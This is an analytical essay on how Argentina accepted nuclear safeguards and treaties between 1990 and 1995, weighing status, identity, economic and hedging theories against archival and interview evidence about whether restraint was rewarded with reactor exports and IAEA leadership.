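# Argentina's research-reactor exports and IAEA leadership as rewards for nuclear restraint

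## Argentina's nuclear programme and the commitments of 1990 to 1995

Argentina was the first country in South America to use nuclear energy. For about thirty years many governments, especially the United States, suspected that its nuclear programme would produce a bomb. Between 1990 and 1995 Argentina accepted a series of treaties and inspections that ruled this out. It is now a leading exporter of research reactors, which it sells through the company INVAP. Since December 2019 an Argentine diplomat, Rafael Grossi, has led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world and promotes its civilian use.

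One simple reading of these facts is that Argentina showed restraint and received business and standing in return. Restraint here means accepting binding limits and inspections between 1990 and 1995, whether or not anyone in Buenos Aires had wanted a weapon.

### Reactors, enrichment and reprocessing

Every reactor splits uranium atoms in a controlled chain reaction, which gives off heat and neutrons. Power reactors use the heat to make steam, which drives a turbine that generates electricity. Research reactors are run for their neutrons, which scientists use to examine materials, train students and make isotopes for hospitals, while the operators carry the heat away. Even a big research reactor gives off only some tens of megawatts of heat, whereas Atucha I, Argentina's oldest nuclear power station, supplies 340 megawatts of electricity and gives off about three times that in heat.

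Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Uranium below 20 per cent is called low-enriched (LEU), and uranium at or above 20 per cent is called highly enriched (HEU). Many power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a weapon typically needs around 90. A plant that can enrich uranium for power reactors can also enrich it for weapons, given more time or a different arrangement of its equipment. The gap between the two levels is also smaller than the percentages suggest, because enriching natural uranium to 4 per cent takes about two-thirds of the work of enriching it to 90.

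Reprocessing poses the same problem as enrichment. Uranium fuel that has been in a reactor contains some plutonium, and a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium, which can then go into new fuel or a bomb. Because of this overlap, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed in an October 2003 article that countries agree to carry out enrichment and reprocessing only under multinational control (quoted in International Peace Institute, 2010). No such rule existed when Argentina built its programme. A country with an uninspected enrichment plant has what specialists call a weapons option, meaning that it is technically able and legally free to build a weapon later, whether or not anyone has decided to.

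### The programme up to 1983

President Juan Perón created the National Atomic Energy Commission (CNEA) by decree on 31 May 1950. It began badly, as Perón had trusted Ronald Richter, an Austrian scientist of doubtful credentials, and dropped him only after two review panels had examined his work in 1952. The commission then became unusually stable for an Argentine public body. Carasales (1999), in *The So-Called Proliferator That Wasn't*, counts only three heads in the thirty years after its first president left, all naval officers, while other state institutions constantly changed leaders and direction. CNEA answered directly to the head of state and had a generous budget.

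Julio Carasales, an Argentine ambassador who had dealt with nuclear affairs for some twenty years, wrote a detailed defence of the programme to show that it had never aimed at a weapon. On the naval officers, for instance, he argues that the Navy never ran the programme, because civilian scientists filled CNEA's directorate and the armed forces, unlike Brazil's, had no nuclear projects of their own. He relies partly on the word of CNEA officials for this.

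CNEA started up its first research reactor, built to a US design, in 1958, and Argentines designed the ones that followed. According to the IAEA (2022), the first studies for Atucha I, the country's first nuclear power station, date from 1964, and commercial operation began in 1974. The German company Siemens supplied the reactor. Argentine firms accounted for 36.7 per cent of the cost but only 13 per cent of the electromechanical components. A second station, Embalse, used Canadian technology and entered commercial service in January 1984. Work on a third, Atucha II, began in 1981. A plan for 1975 to 1985 had included three more 600-megawatt stations and, eventually, purely Argentine designs, but the economy deteriorated and the government put money into hydroelectric dams instead.

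INVAP, a technology company owned by Río Negro province, was founded in the same period, in 1976. It designs and builds research reactors, satellites, medical equipment and other complex systems. It worked with CNEA on the project that most alarmed foreign governments, a uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Río Negro. The plant used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force a uranium gas through membranes that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. International inspectors had no access to it. Argentina's research reactors needed enriched fuel, but its power stations ran on natural uranium. In November 1983, weeks before the last military government handed power to an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, CNEA announced that it could enrich uranium. Carasales saw the announcement as completing a long pursuit of independence from foreign suppliers, since the country could now produce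 and process its own fuel at every stage.

### What Argentina had refused

The plant would have worried other countries less if Argentina had accepted the usual assurances. It had turned down nearly all of them.

Successive governments refused to join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. Argentine diplomats called this discrimination. Argentina signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, a 1967 agreement that makes Latin America a zone free of nuclear weapons, but left it unratified. Argentina insisted on a right to peaceful nuclear explosions, for purposes such as excavation. Carasales, who defends most of the old policy, finds this demand hard to explain because Argentina had no project that required such explosions. He thinks officials probably wanted to be able to respond in kind if Brazil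 set off a device.

Argentina's refusal to accept full-scope safeguards, under which inspectors check all of a country's nuclear material, mattered most in practice. It accepted inspection of individual facilities acquired with foreign help, but not of those it built alone. For example, the IAEA's *The text of the instruments connected with the Agency's assistance to Argentina* records that, under an agreement of December 1964, the agency applied safeguards to a research and isotope-production reactor it had helped Argentina set up.

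Carasales gives two motives, both unrelated to nuclear weapons, for Argentina's refusal to accept full inspection. Argentina hoped to sell nuclear technology and feared that foreign inspectors would steal its secrets. It also used the prospect of partial inspection as leverage with suppliers. When a supplier hesitated over an export licence, Argentine negotiators would point out that a sale would bring IAEA inspection, whereas a refusal would lead Argentina to develop the same technology at home without inspection. CNEA officials told Carasales that the tactic often worked, though he could not link it to any particular purchase. If they were right, accepting full inspection would have deprived Argentina of this leverage.

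Argentina's relations with Brazil changed before its nuclear policy did. The two military governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. From 1985, Alfonsín and his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney, exchanged visits and information, and Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu. None of this was enforceable, and no outsider could check it. Alfonsín also did not change Argentina's position on the NPT and Tlatelolco.

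### The commitments, in order

Carlos Menem, who became Argentina's president in 1989, turned goodwill into obligations. Brazil also moved toward nuclear restraint. In September 1990 its president, Fernando Collor de Mello, sealed a shaft at the Serra do Cachimbo site and renounced peaceful nuclear explosions in a speech at the United Nations, according to the Wilson Center.

On 28 November 1990, Menem and Collor signed a declaration on common nuclear policy at Foz do Iguaçu, on the border. Burns (1990), in *Declaration on the Common Nuclear Policy of Brazil and Argentina*, circulated the text to the commissioners of the US nuclear regulator. The presidents approved a common system of accounting and control for all nuclear activities in both countries. As first steps, the two governments had 45 days to exchange lists of all their nuclear facilities and declarations of the material they held,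 and to inspect each other's central records. They also undertook to negotiate a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA and to work towards bringing the Treaty of Tlatelolco into full force. In the Spanish text, the Tlatelolco steps come after the conclusion of the safeguards agreement, which is the order the two countries followed. The English translation reverses that order.

On 18 July 1991, the foreign ministers of Argentina and Brazil signed a treaty at Guadalajara, Mexico, that gave the policy legal force. It commits both countries to using nuclear energy exclusively for peaceful purposes and, according to a summary by Nuclear Engineering International, to abstaining from the testing, use and manufacture of nuclear explosives. They renounce peaceful nuclear explosions only until the technology can be distinguished from that of a bomb. For a quarter of a century, Argentina had rejected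 the argument that the two were indistinguishable.

The treaty also created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), through which the two countries inspect each other. Facilities record all their nuclear material, and inspectors check the records against what they find. ABACC had carried out 1,000 inspections by 2000 and 3,000 by 2018, according to its *Messages from the Secretaries*.

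On 13 December 1991, Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party safeguards agreement. Inspections by the two neighbours alone could not reassure other countries, since in principle the two might collude, and the agreement addressed that concern. Its first article, as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), obliges both states to accept safeguards "on all nuclear material in all nuclear activities" on their territory or under their control anywhere. When the agreement took effect on 4 March 1994, Pilcaniyeu came under these safeguards too.

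The agreement provides for the IAEA to make its own measurements and observations, so it does not have to rely on ABACC's. If the IAEA's governing board finds that it cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed out of explosives, it can report the matter to the UN Security Council under the agency's statute. The agreement also addresses Argentina's long-standing concern about industrial secrets. Inspectors may ask only for the minimum information they need, and a government can require them to examine sensitive designs on its own premises rather than have the documents sent to Vienna.

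Argentina ratified the Treaty of Tlatelolco on 18 January 1994, after the treaty's members unanimously adopted amendments that Argentina had proposed with Brazil, Chile and Mexico. The treaty bars members from making or acquiring nuclear weapons, or hosting another country's. Argentina had always found it easier to accept in principle than the NPT, because it puts all Latin American states on the same footing.

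In 1994 Argentina joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common rules for nuclear exports. Membership is a political commitment, not a treaty obligation. Argentina had followed the group's rules since 1992. It also already required its customers to accept IAEA safeguards, use what they bought for peaceful purposes, and get its consent before reselling it.

Argentina joined the NPT on 10 February 1995. Menem had put the treaty to Congress the previous July, and both chambers approved it quickly, though the opposition parties voted against it. The NPT requires safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use. Under its third article, quoted in a chapter by the International Peace Institute (2010), members may also supply states without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, only under safeguards.

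How much the NPT added is debatable. Carasales holds that the earlier agreements, taken together, were already broader and stricter. He has a good case, since Argentina had two sets of inspectors where most NPT members had one, and Tlatelolco's ban on hosting foreign weapons has no equivalent in the NPT. But the NPT did remove one ambiguity, because it bans every nuclear explosive device, with no proviso that future technology might make peaceful explosives distinguishable from weapons. Carasales explains the decision to join mostly in terms of reputation. The NPT had come to stand for non-proliferation itself, and staying out would have left doubt about whether Argentina meant what it had signed elsewhere.

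### What Argentina remained free to do

None of these agreements required Argentina to dismantle its nuclear industry. The preamble to the four-party agreement reaffirms the right to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the articles require inspectors to avoid hampering economic and technological development. Argentina could keep enriching uranium and could reprocess fuel if it declared the material and let inspectors check it. The safeguards agreement sets no upper limit on enrichment. CNEA closed Pilcaniyeu in the 1990s and reopened it in 2010, and neither decision breached any agreement Argentina had signed.

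The agreement still allowed some military uses. Article 13 permits nuclear propulsion, including for submarines, under special procedures that replace the ordinary ones while the material is in use. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the defence minister, Nilda Garré, announced a plan in June 2010 to develop nuclear propulsion for naval vessels, but said it was too early to tell whether these would be icebreakers or submarines. Argentina could also export reactors, fuel and isotopes, subject to safeguards in the buyer's country and notice to the IAEA.

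The commitments removed Argentina's legal option to develop nuclear weapons but left much of its technical capability in place, under inspection. Inspectors' access was limited, however. Since the 1990s the IAEA has asked states to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to sites that a government has not declared. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group recognised the four-party agreement as an alternative to the protocol in its rules on sensitive exports, so Argentina and Brazil did not have to sign the protocol to meet those rules.

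### Three claims inside one story

The story that restraint paid contains three separate claims, and one could hold while the others fail.

The first is that Argentina gave something up. It certainly gave up legal freedom, secrecy and a bargaining tactic. But Carasales insists that there was no weapons programme to cancel, and if he is right, Argentina gave up less than foreign suspicions suggested.

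The second claim is that Argentina won the reactor exports and the IAEA post because of its restraint. They came after the restraint, but that is weak evidence of cause, especially since Argentina had sold research reactors abroad before 1990. The claim depends on whether buyers and voting governments would have chosen differently if Argentina had stayed outside the treaties.

The third claim is that reactor exports and IAEA leadership satisfied the ambition behind the programme. Carasales describes that ambition as pride in mastering a technology that people associated with highly developed nations, together with a dislike of foreigners inspecting it. An export contract or an election to lead the IAEA could add to that pride and still leave Argentines wanting more from their nuclear programme than their governments would fund.

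## Theories of why a state might accept civilian standing instead of a weapons option

Many theorists would doubt that a state could be content with reactor exports and a leadership post at the IAEA instead of a bomb. *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation*, by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, describes a field that realists have traditionally dominated, at least in the United States. Realists hold that nuclear weapons are so valuable to states that only strong controls on supply can stop them spreading. A realist would probably say that suppliers pressured Argentina until it gave in, and that the exports and the post were consolation. Hymans, who did fieldwork in Argentina, thinks realist intuitions fit the history of proliferation badly. He belongs to a rival camp that asks why a government would want the bomb at all.

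A state might accept civilian standing instead of a weapons option because of status, national identity, economic interest or caution. Each explanation predicts something different about what Argentina would have done with its reactors and its enrichment plant.

### Esteem on another dimension

Social identity theory, from psychology, holds that people want their groups to be distinctive and to compare well with others. Larson and Shevchenko (2010), in *Status Seekers*, apply it to China and Russia, whose standing as great powers suffered after the Tiananmen Square repression and the break-up of the Soviet Union. They argue that the theory identifies the types of strategy a state may use to raise its relative status and suggests how other states should respond.

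Scholars usually call these strategies mobility, competition and creativity. A state that chooses mobility adopts the rules of a higher-ranked group in the hope of admission. One that chooses competition tries to surpass the leading states in the areas where they lead. A creative state seeks esteem in a different area where it can excel, so a country without nuclear weapons might become known for building good research reactors. Argentina may have used two strategies at once, since joining the NPT and the Nuclear Suppliers Group looks like mobility and exporting reactors looks like creativity.

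Creativity works only if higher-ranked states accept it. Argentina can call itself a leader in research reactors, but the title means little if the United States and other nuclear powers regard the business as trivial or suspicious. They can acknowledge the claim by buying a reactor, giving Argentina a seat where export rules are made, or voting for its candidate. Argentina's satisfaction should therefore last only as long as the acknowledgement does. The strategy also need not be permanent. Goldman, in *Turkish Foreign Policy and Social Identity Theory*, describes Turkey as moving from creativity to competition.

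The main objection is that a desire for status could lead a state either to build a bomb or to forgo one, so the motive explains very little. One of the usual explanations for proliferation is that a state seeking prestige will want nuclear weapons to join the most exclusive group. The psychology of status also does not settle what a state will do if others keep refusing it recognition. Whether it turns to military rivalry depends on whether people at the time see weapons as a mark of rank and whether its leaders think they could succeed.

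Status theorists answer that what earns a state prestige changes over time. Conquest and colonies once raised a state's standing, but largely stopped doing so after 1945. Applying the theory to Argentina therefore requires knowing what its leaders, and the states they looked up to, considered prestigious around 1990. If nuclear weapons had lost their prestige by then, the theory predicts the civilian route. This is a fair reply, but it means that much of the explanation comes from the history of international norms.

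It is also somewhat unclear whose esteem mattered to Argentina. *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* (Dunlap, 2021) describes a period when the two neighbours competed for prestige while their nuclear officials made unexpected progress towards technical cooperation. If Argentina's government measured itself against Brazil, it may have cared less about approval from Washington.

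### What leaders think their nation is

In *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, Hymans argues that the decision lies with individual leaders. Nobody can reliably predict whether a bomb will make a country safer, so leaders fall back on beliefs they already hold. He calls the relevant belief, which leaders bring with them into office, a national identity conception. It is a leader's sense of what the nation naturally stands for and how high it naturally stands compared with others. The conception concerns a particular rival or set of rivals, so a leader can see the nation one way in relation to a neighbour and another way in relation to a superpower.

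Hymans sorts leaders in two ways, both based on how they see their nation and its rival. "Sportsmanlike" leaders place the two within a wider shared identity, as opposing teams share a sport, while "oppositional" leaders see only "us against them". Separately, "nationalists" think their nation is naturally the rival's equal or better, while "subalterns" think it ranks below.

Combining the answers gives four types, which differ in their emotions. Oppositional leaders feel fear and nationalists feel pride.

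An oppositional nationalist leader feels both fear and pride, and wants the bomb. Fear makes the threat look larger, makes it harder to tell destructive force from usable power, and makes the leader hurry. Out of pride, the leader also believes that the country can build a bomb on its own and avoid accidents with it. Hymans argues that when such a person takes power, that is almost enough for the country to decide to build, provided that it has some nuclear experience and is dealing intensely with its rival, and that the leader has a fair degree of control over the state. His example, in *Understanding the Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, is Atal Behari Vajpayee, who ordered India's nuclear test within weeks of becoming prime minister in March 1998.

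An oppositional subaltern is a leader who is frightened but doubts that the country could manage a nuclear force, and so looks for a superpower's protection. A sportsmanlike nationalist is proud but not afraid. Such a leader sees no use for a bomb but may want a large home-grown nuclear industry, for development and prestige, and may resent a treaty that divides countries into haves and have-nots. A sportsmanlike subaltern is neither proud nor afraid, wants only as much nuclear technology as makes economic sense, and welcomes treaties because they give weaker states formal rights.

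Hymans (2009), in *Argentina's nuclear ambition*, classes Argentina's presidents before the 1990s as sportsmanlike nationalists. If he is right, civilian standing could not have been the reason Argentina abstained from nuclear weapons, because its leaders did not want them. Nor would it persuade an oppositional nationalist, who does not decide by weighing gains against losses. It could still persuade a sportsmanlike nationalist to sign a treaty and admit inspectors, which such a leader otherwise refuses to do.

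A government that wanted to keep a weapon within reach would also refuse inspections and build an enrichment plant. Hymans argues that sportsmanlike nationalists know their policies make a weapon possible, but that knowing this is different from wanting one. He adds that they will probably moderate their policies if they come to believe they are being drawn into an arms race with a rival. He also points out that the conventional explanations don't fit Argentina well. By his estimate, it had the latent capacity for a weapon from 1961. It faced stronger powers in Brazil and Britain, aspired to regional leadership and had a well-placed nuclear bureaucracy, yet no president decided to build a weapon.

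A more important limit here is that Hymans designed his theory to explain the decision to acquire the bomb. He calls joining a treaty or seeking technological independence "ancillary" matters, which ordinary politics or a cost-benefit calculation probably explains better. Everything Argentina did between 1990 and 1995 falls into this class, so the theory supports only tentative conclusions about its restraint, even though it supports confident ones about the bomb.

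### Coalitions that need the world economy

In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994), the political scientist Etel Solingen studied "fence-sitters", states reluctant to commit fully and effectively to giving up nuclear weapons. Some had changed their nuclear policies even though their security worries had stayed more or less constant for thirty years. She concluded that security alone could not explain the changes, so she looked to ordinary politics, specifically the coalitions that held power.

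A liberalising coalition typically brings together large banks, exporters, firms that can survive without state protection, and the state's monetary agencies. Its members depend on foreign credit, markets and technology, which nuclear ambiguity puts at risk. Restraint can bring debt relief, export markets, investment and aid, which the coalition can use to keep support at home. Its opponents are firms that compete with imports, state employees, politicians who depend on patronage, and sometimes the armed forces. An independent nuclear programme suits these inward-looking groups because it symbolises self-reliance.

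Solingen argues that liberalisers give up the weapons option partly for economic gain and partly because they want a smaller state, which includes cutting an expensive, secretive nuclear bureaucracy. By her account, the navy had controlled Argentina's programme unchallenged for over 35 years (which Carasales disputes) until Menem gave it to his director of planning, whose main aim was to privatise it. She describes the new policy as mostly harming the civilian nuclear industry, while the rewards came as loans, trade and investment. Later reactor exports would then be at best a by-product of the policy rather than a reward for restraint.

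South Korea is Solingen's clearest case. Its leaders considered nuclear weapons in 1971, when the economy relied on foreign loans, markets and technology. After the United States threatened a major break in economic relations, they cancelled the early programme, and in 1975 they ratified the NPT. In *Author's Response*, Solingen later restated to reviewers of her book *Nuclear Logics* her argument that leaders who keep power through growth and engagement with the global economy have reason to avoid the economic, political and reputational damage of acquiring nuclear weapons.

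But South Korea was also under American military protection, and one could argue that the alliance explains its nuclear restraint. Solingen answers that such guarantees are neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. They played no part in the decisions of Egypt, Argentina, Brazil or South Africa, and superpower commitments failed to persuade North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan or Israel. This is convincing for Argentina. China is harder for her to explain because it sought a place in the world economy while resisting other international rules. She concedes that she has found a pattern and not an infallible rule, and argues that other states were becoming less willing to let a government choose which rules to follow.

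The theory also yields no firm prediction for Argentina until Menem's presidency. Solingen describes the two camps there as roughly matched for much of the period after the Second World War, which prevented any clear strategy.

### Keeping the option open

In *Never Say Never Again*, Ariel Levite asks why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that people feared in the 1960s never appeared. He gives most of the credit to the United States, which created a political climate that encouraged governments to forgo weapons or hold back their programmes. But he warns that some of these governments may resume weapons development under certain circumstances. He uses the term "nuclear hedging" for a national strategy between pursuing a weapon and rolling a programme back.

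Membership in the NPT does not prevent a state from keeping a weapons option. A chapter published by Brookings (2016) describes members that maintain the capability to produce weapons quickly, as a hedge against future threats. Specialists call this capability "latency," and any enrichment or reprocessing plant provides some of it.

A civilian reactor industry would lower costs for a government that hedges by keeping a weapons option open. Foreign customers help pay for engineers, workshops and suppliers that the state would otherwise have to support alone, and the work needs no secrecy. Civilian standing would then help finance the weapons option instead of replacing it. But skill in designing research reactors does not by itself produce bomb material, so a hedging government would have to care most about its enrichment plant.

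The theory is almost impossible to disprove, because if every enrichment plant brings latency, any government that owns one can look like a hedger, whatever it intended. The organisers of a Wilson Center workshop raised this problem when they asked whether latency is a condition or a strategy. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, considers latency real but calls the concept "slippery". Hymans makes a related point about "virtual" arsenals, whose parts exist but remain unassembled. If assembling them were a minor step, India's and Pakistan's decisions in 1998 to declare themselves nuclear powers would not have shaken South Asia as they did.

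Levite (2019) accepts that scholars must consider alternative explanations for what looks like weapons activity, and that good work on the subject depends on high-quality primary data. The best defence of the hedging account is therefore to treat it as a claim about intentions, which documents and testimony could confirm or refute but an inventory of facilities could not.

### What each account predicts for Argentina

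None of these theorists set out to explain sales of research reactors, so the table's entries on exports and buyers are inferences from their arguments. Hymans has two rows because his theory has different implications for the two types of leader most plausible in Argentina.

| Account | When exports should begin | Who the buyers should be | What happens if recognition fades | How the state treats enrichment |
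|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larson and Shevchenko: status | At any time, but the sales that bring most esteem come after restraint | Advanced states, or buyers whose choice advanced states respect | A search for esteem elsewhere, or a turn to open rivalry | Keeps it if leading states respect it; gives it up if it costs their respect |
| Hymans: sportsmanlike nationalist | As soon as the technology is ready, with or without restraint | Any country, especially where a sale shows independence from the major powers | More defiance and self-reliance, but no bomb | Builds and keeps it for autonomy and prestige |
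| Hymans: sportsmanlike subaltern | When there is money in it | Paying customers to whom no major power objects | Little change | Closes it unless it makes economic sense |
| Solingen: liberalising coalition | Mainly after the commitments open markets and technology | Paying customers acceptable to the United States and to lenders | Little change while trade and credit continue; a reversal if an inward-looking coalition takes power | Cuts it as a costly state project |
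| Levite: hedging | Before and after restraint, without a break | Anyone whose orders keep the engineers employed | Little change unless threats grow or American influence weakens | Keeps it, even at a loss |

Several of these predictions coincide. A proud government with no interest in weapons and a cautious one that wants to keep them within reach would both sell reactors early and keep enrichment after it stopped making commercial sense. CNEA's decisions to build Pilcaniyeu without inspection and to reopen it in 2010 fit either motive. Neither motive easily explains why the plant closed in between, though the cautious government might have accepted the closure if enough of the expertise survived. The plant's history cannot establish the motive, so choosing between these two explanations depends on what officials wrote and said.

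The explanations overlap in a different way under Menem. A liberalising coalition would join the NPT and shut an uneconomic plant, but so would a leader who saw Argentina as a "sportsmanlike subaltern". Both explanations may apply to Menem, since a president who believes that his country cannot stand alone has a good reason to open its economy. Distinguishing between them would require a decision in which economic advantage and the leader's view of Argentina's rank favoured different choices.

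Status and economic interest are also hard to tell apart when a rich country buys a reactor, because the seller gains both money and esteem. The same is true when Argentina drops a customer Washington distrusts, which protects both its reputation and its access to credit. Better evidence would be a contract that INVAP pursued at a loss for prestige, or a profitable one it turned down because the sale would earn no esteem from the leading states. An international post is also useful evidence because it brings standing but little revenue.

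Timing distinguishes the accounts somewhat better. Argentina's reactor sales before 1990 fit the nationalist and hedging accounts. Solingen's account can explain them only as products of an earlier policy of self-reliance, and status theory can explain them only if they brought less esteem than later sales. The column on fading recognition is the most useful for telling the accounts apart. If foreign esteem kept Argentina content with a civilian role, losing it should have changed Argentine behaviour even when threats, trade and the governing coalition stayed the same. In the other accounts, losing esteem would not by itself lead the country to reconsider its restraint.

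## What archives, memoirs and interviews say Argentina gave up, and why

Argentina's government could have built its enrichment plant out of pride, out of caution or because it wanted a bomb. To work out which, historians depend on what officials wrote at the time and said later. Almost every Argentine official who has spoken about the plant had some reason to deny wanting a weapon, so it matters who they were and how researchers questioned them.

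### Carasales's denial and his concession

Carasales denies most firmly that the treaties forced Argentina to halt a weapons project: "There was no project to cancel." His evidence is mostly what foreign ministry and CNEA officials told him. They were well placed to know of a weapons project, but they also had the most to lose by admitting to one. Carasales was hardly neutral himself. He took part in the Tlatelolco negotiations in the 1960s, later led Argentina's delegation to the disarmament conference in Geneva, and in 1987 published a book on Argentina and the NPT called *El desarme de los desarmados* ("the disarmament of the disarmed").

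He also argues that a bomb would have been useless. No quarrel with Chile or Brazil was worth a nuclear war, which would have harmed the attacker as well as its neighbour. A Latin American state that built a bomb would have faced sanctions from the major powers, and perhaps force. He admits that the 1982 war with Britain over the Falklands (Malvinas) was the only time in Argentina's history when some Argentines wished for nuclear weapons, but he thinks they would not have changed the outcome against Britain's much larger arsenal. On prestige, he points out that India's 1998 tests hurt its chances of a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

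These are good reasons not to build a bomb, but they don't show that nobody wanted one. The military regime that started the secret enrichment project also ordered the 1982 invasion, which Carasales himself regards as risky and senseless.

Carasales then concedes that it is "probable" that Argentina's peaceful policy had one unspoken exception. Argentina's leaders assumed that if Brazil built a weapon, or even set off a "peaceful" explosion, they would have to do the same. They never announced this, but General Juan Guglialmelli, an influential strategist, discussed it in his journal *Estrategia* between 1974 and 1982. In 1974 he also proposed a nuclear agreement with Brazil that would have made such precautions unnecessary. Carasales thinks the exception helps to explain why Argentine governments avoided treaties that would have restricted their choices. He grants that foreigners who called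 Argentine policy ambiguous were not being arbitrary.

A government that expects to match its neighbour's bomb, refuses binding commitments and builds an uninspected enrichment plant has a weapons option and a use for it. Carasales denies that there was a weapons programme, but not that there was an option. He leaves open whether keeping the option was ever a policy, and says only that it had gone by the beginning of the 1990s.

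Carasales reports in a footnote a poll he commissioned in May 1996 of more than 1,000 people in Buenos Aires and its suburbs. Forty per cent agreed with the government's decision to give up the option of making nuclear weapons, 38 per cent thought Argentina should have kept the option, and 9 per cent thought it should have made the weapons. Support for keeping the option was higher among the young and the most educated. The results surprised Carasales, who doubts that a single poll gives an accurate picture. The poll suggests that many people in the capital thought their country had given up something worth having, but it doesn't show what officials wanted in the 1970s.

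### Karp's reply and the Condor II missile

Aaron Karp, of Old Dominion University, objected to the article in a letter to the journal that had published it, and Carasales replied. In their exchange, *Argentina and the Bomb* (Karp and Carasales, 2000), the two agree on more than their tone suggests. Karp accepts that no president signed a decree to build a weapon, that Argentina was never determined to get one, and that a national consensus gradually formed in which the bomb had little or no place. But he thinks it "stretches credulity" to conclude that there was never a programme.

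Karp's case is circumstantial. Argentina had a large nuclear programme, led by naval officers, which he describes as under military control. It aimed to master the whole fuel cycle, which a country needs to make its own bomb material. Argentina refused inspection and would not join the NPT. During the 1980s it also invested heavily in the Condor II, an intermediate-range ballistic missile that Karp regards as the obvious companion to a nuclear weapon. In his view, powerful groups in Argentina kept the option of building a bomb open at little expense by taking up technology as it became available. He believes that a shortage of money and foreign technology, not Alfonsín's government, slowed them down in the 1980s.

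The Condor II missile is the only item on this list that a civilian fuel programme cannot explain. Karp says it is impossible to understand why the air force held on to the missile when Menem was trying to cancel it, unless there was a nuclear weapons programme. Carasales had already addressed this briefly in his article, attributing the missile to a faction of the air force and saying that in his experience of policymaking nobody had ever proposed putting an atomic weapon on it.

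Both arguments are weak. A diplomat might not have known what air force officers were planning. But officers may defend an expensive project for many reasons, such as wanting a long-range conventional missile. Karp offers no document or witness connecting the missile to CNEA's work. His inference would be much stronger if the missile and the enrichment plant had shared managers, money or a timetable.

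Karp's larger worry is precedent. He asks whether proliferation is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. He argues that if outsiders must first prove that a government has decided to build a bomb, they could not have pressed North Korea in the early 1990s, and could not have called India a dedicated proliferator until March 1998, when it made the decision that led to its tests two months later. He would judge governments by whether they accept inspection and treaties, and treat those that refuse as suspect.

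Carasales replied that he had no room to answer point by point, and he did not return to the Condor II or the Brazilian exception. He complained that Karp's rule could expose countries to severe sanctions because of rumours and hearsay, much of it from American magazines. He added that the United States had done more than any other country to enlarge its nuclear arsenal, and noted that many countries had placed high hopes in peaceful nuclear explosions in the 1950s.

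Karp's rule is sensible for governments that have to act before they can be sure, but it does not settle what happened in Argentina. The United States could have been right to press Argentina in 1980 even if Argentina had no weapons programme. Karp and Carasales disagree about the history mainly because Karp applies the word "programme" to preserving an option, while Carasales applies it only to making a weapon.

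### Hymans and the builder of the enrichment plant

Hymans began his research with a suspicion close to Karp's. He interviewed Conrado Varotto, the physicist behind both INVAP and the secret enrichment project, for about two hours in Buenos Aires. Varotto was curt and guarded until near the end, when he said Argentina could have built a bomb but had not, "because the bomb was not in our hearts."

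Varotto was defending his own reputation and that of a company he had founded, so his word alone would prove little. Hymans believed him only after much more research. He concluded that even the military presidents had never seen the rivalry with Brazil as a fight to the death, and that Argentina's leaders considered a bomb a "strategic absurdity". In his chapter on Argentina, Hymans says it is hard to find any significant figure in the country's politics who wanted one. He adds that until the 1990s foreign pressure mainly made Argentines keener to acquire the technologies that North Americans wanted to deny them.

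It is hard to prove that nobody wanted nuclear weapons, especially when anyone who did would have kept quiet. But Hymans also found a military purpose in the programme, which suggests he was not trying to clear it. He says the strategic aim of the Pilcaniyeu plant was to supply fuel for nuclear submarines. CNEA officials had described a much more limited naval interest to Carasales, insisting that the navy had shown interest in only one nuclear development, a small reactor that could have powered a submarine, and that it was never completed.

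This discrepancy could mean that CNEA officials played down one military use of the plant, and if so, they might have hidden another. But a submarine project would also explain why a country whose power stations ran on natural uranium wanted to enrich uranium in secret, even if it had no plan for a bomb. The 1991 safeguards agreement permits naval propulsion, so if submarine fuel was the goal, Argentina gave up the secrecy of the work but could still pursue it.

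### The 2012 meeting in Rio de Janeiro

*The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) contains the transcript of a three-day meeting in March 2012, at which seven former officials discussed the nuclear relationship between Argentina and Brazil with a group of scholars. The meeting was organised to make it harder for the officials to give a neater version of events, as a witness interviewed alone can do unchallenged. The scholars had given the officials a briefing book of about 200 pages of documents, and the organisers had interviewed the officials beforehand. At the meeting, the organisers compared the officials' accounts and asked what would have happened if governments had acted differently.

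Three of the seven were Argentine. Oscar Camilión was ambassador to Brazil under the military government and later foreign minister and defence minister. Adolfo Saracho ran the foreign ministry's first department for nuclear affairs under Alfonsín. Roberto Ornstein headed CNEA's international affairs from 1979 to 1995 and was still advising the commission. Two more Argentine officials had accepted but could not attend.

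The editors say their greatest difficulty was that witnesses tended to describe cooperation as smoother than the documents show it was. They explain the motive by noting that both countries present their mutual inspections as a resounding success and use them as a defence against more intrusive inspection from outside. An Argentine who recalled wanting a bomb, or fearing that Brazil was about to get one, would have weakened that defence.

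Even allowing for this, the editors conclude that the few people who argued for a weapons programme had no political success, and the officers they cite as voicing such views were Brazilian. They also note that the CIA, which thought a nuclear rivalry between the two countries could escalate, later reported that neither had a weapons programme. That report carries some weight because the agency's analysts had no motive to clear Argentina, though they could have missed a small project.

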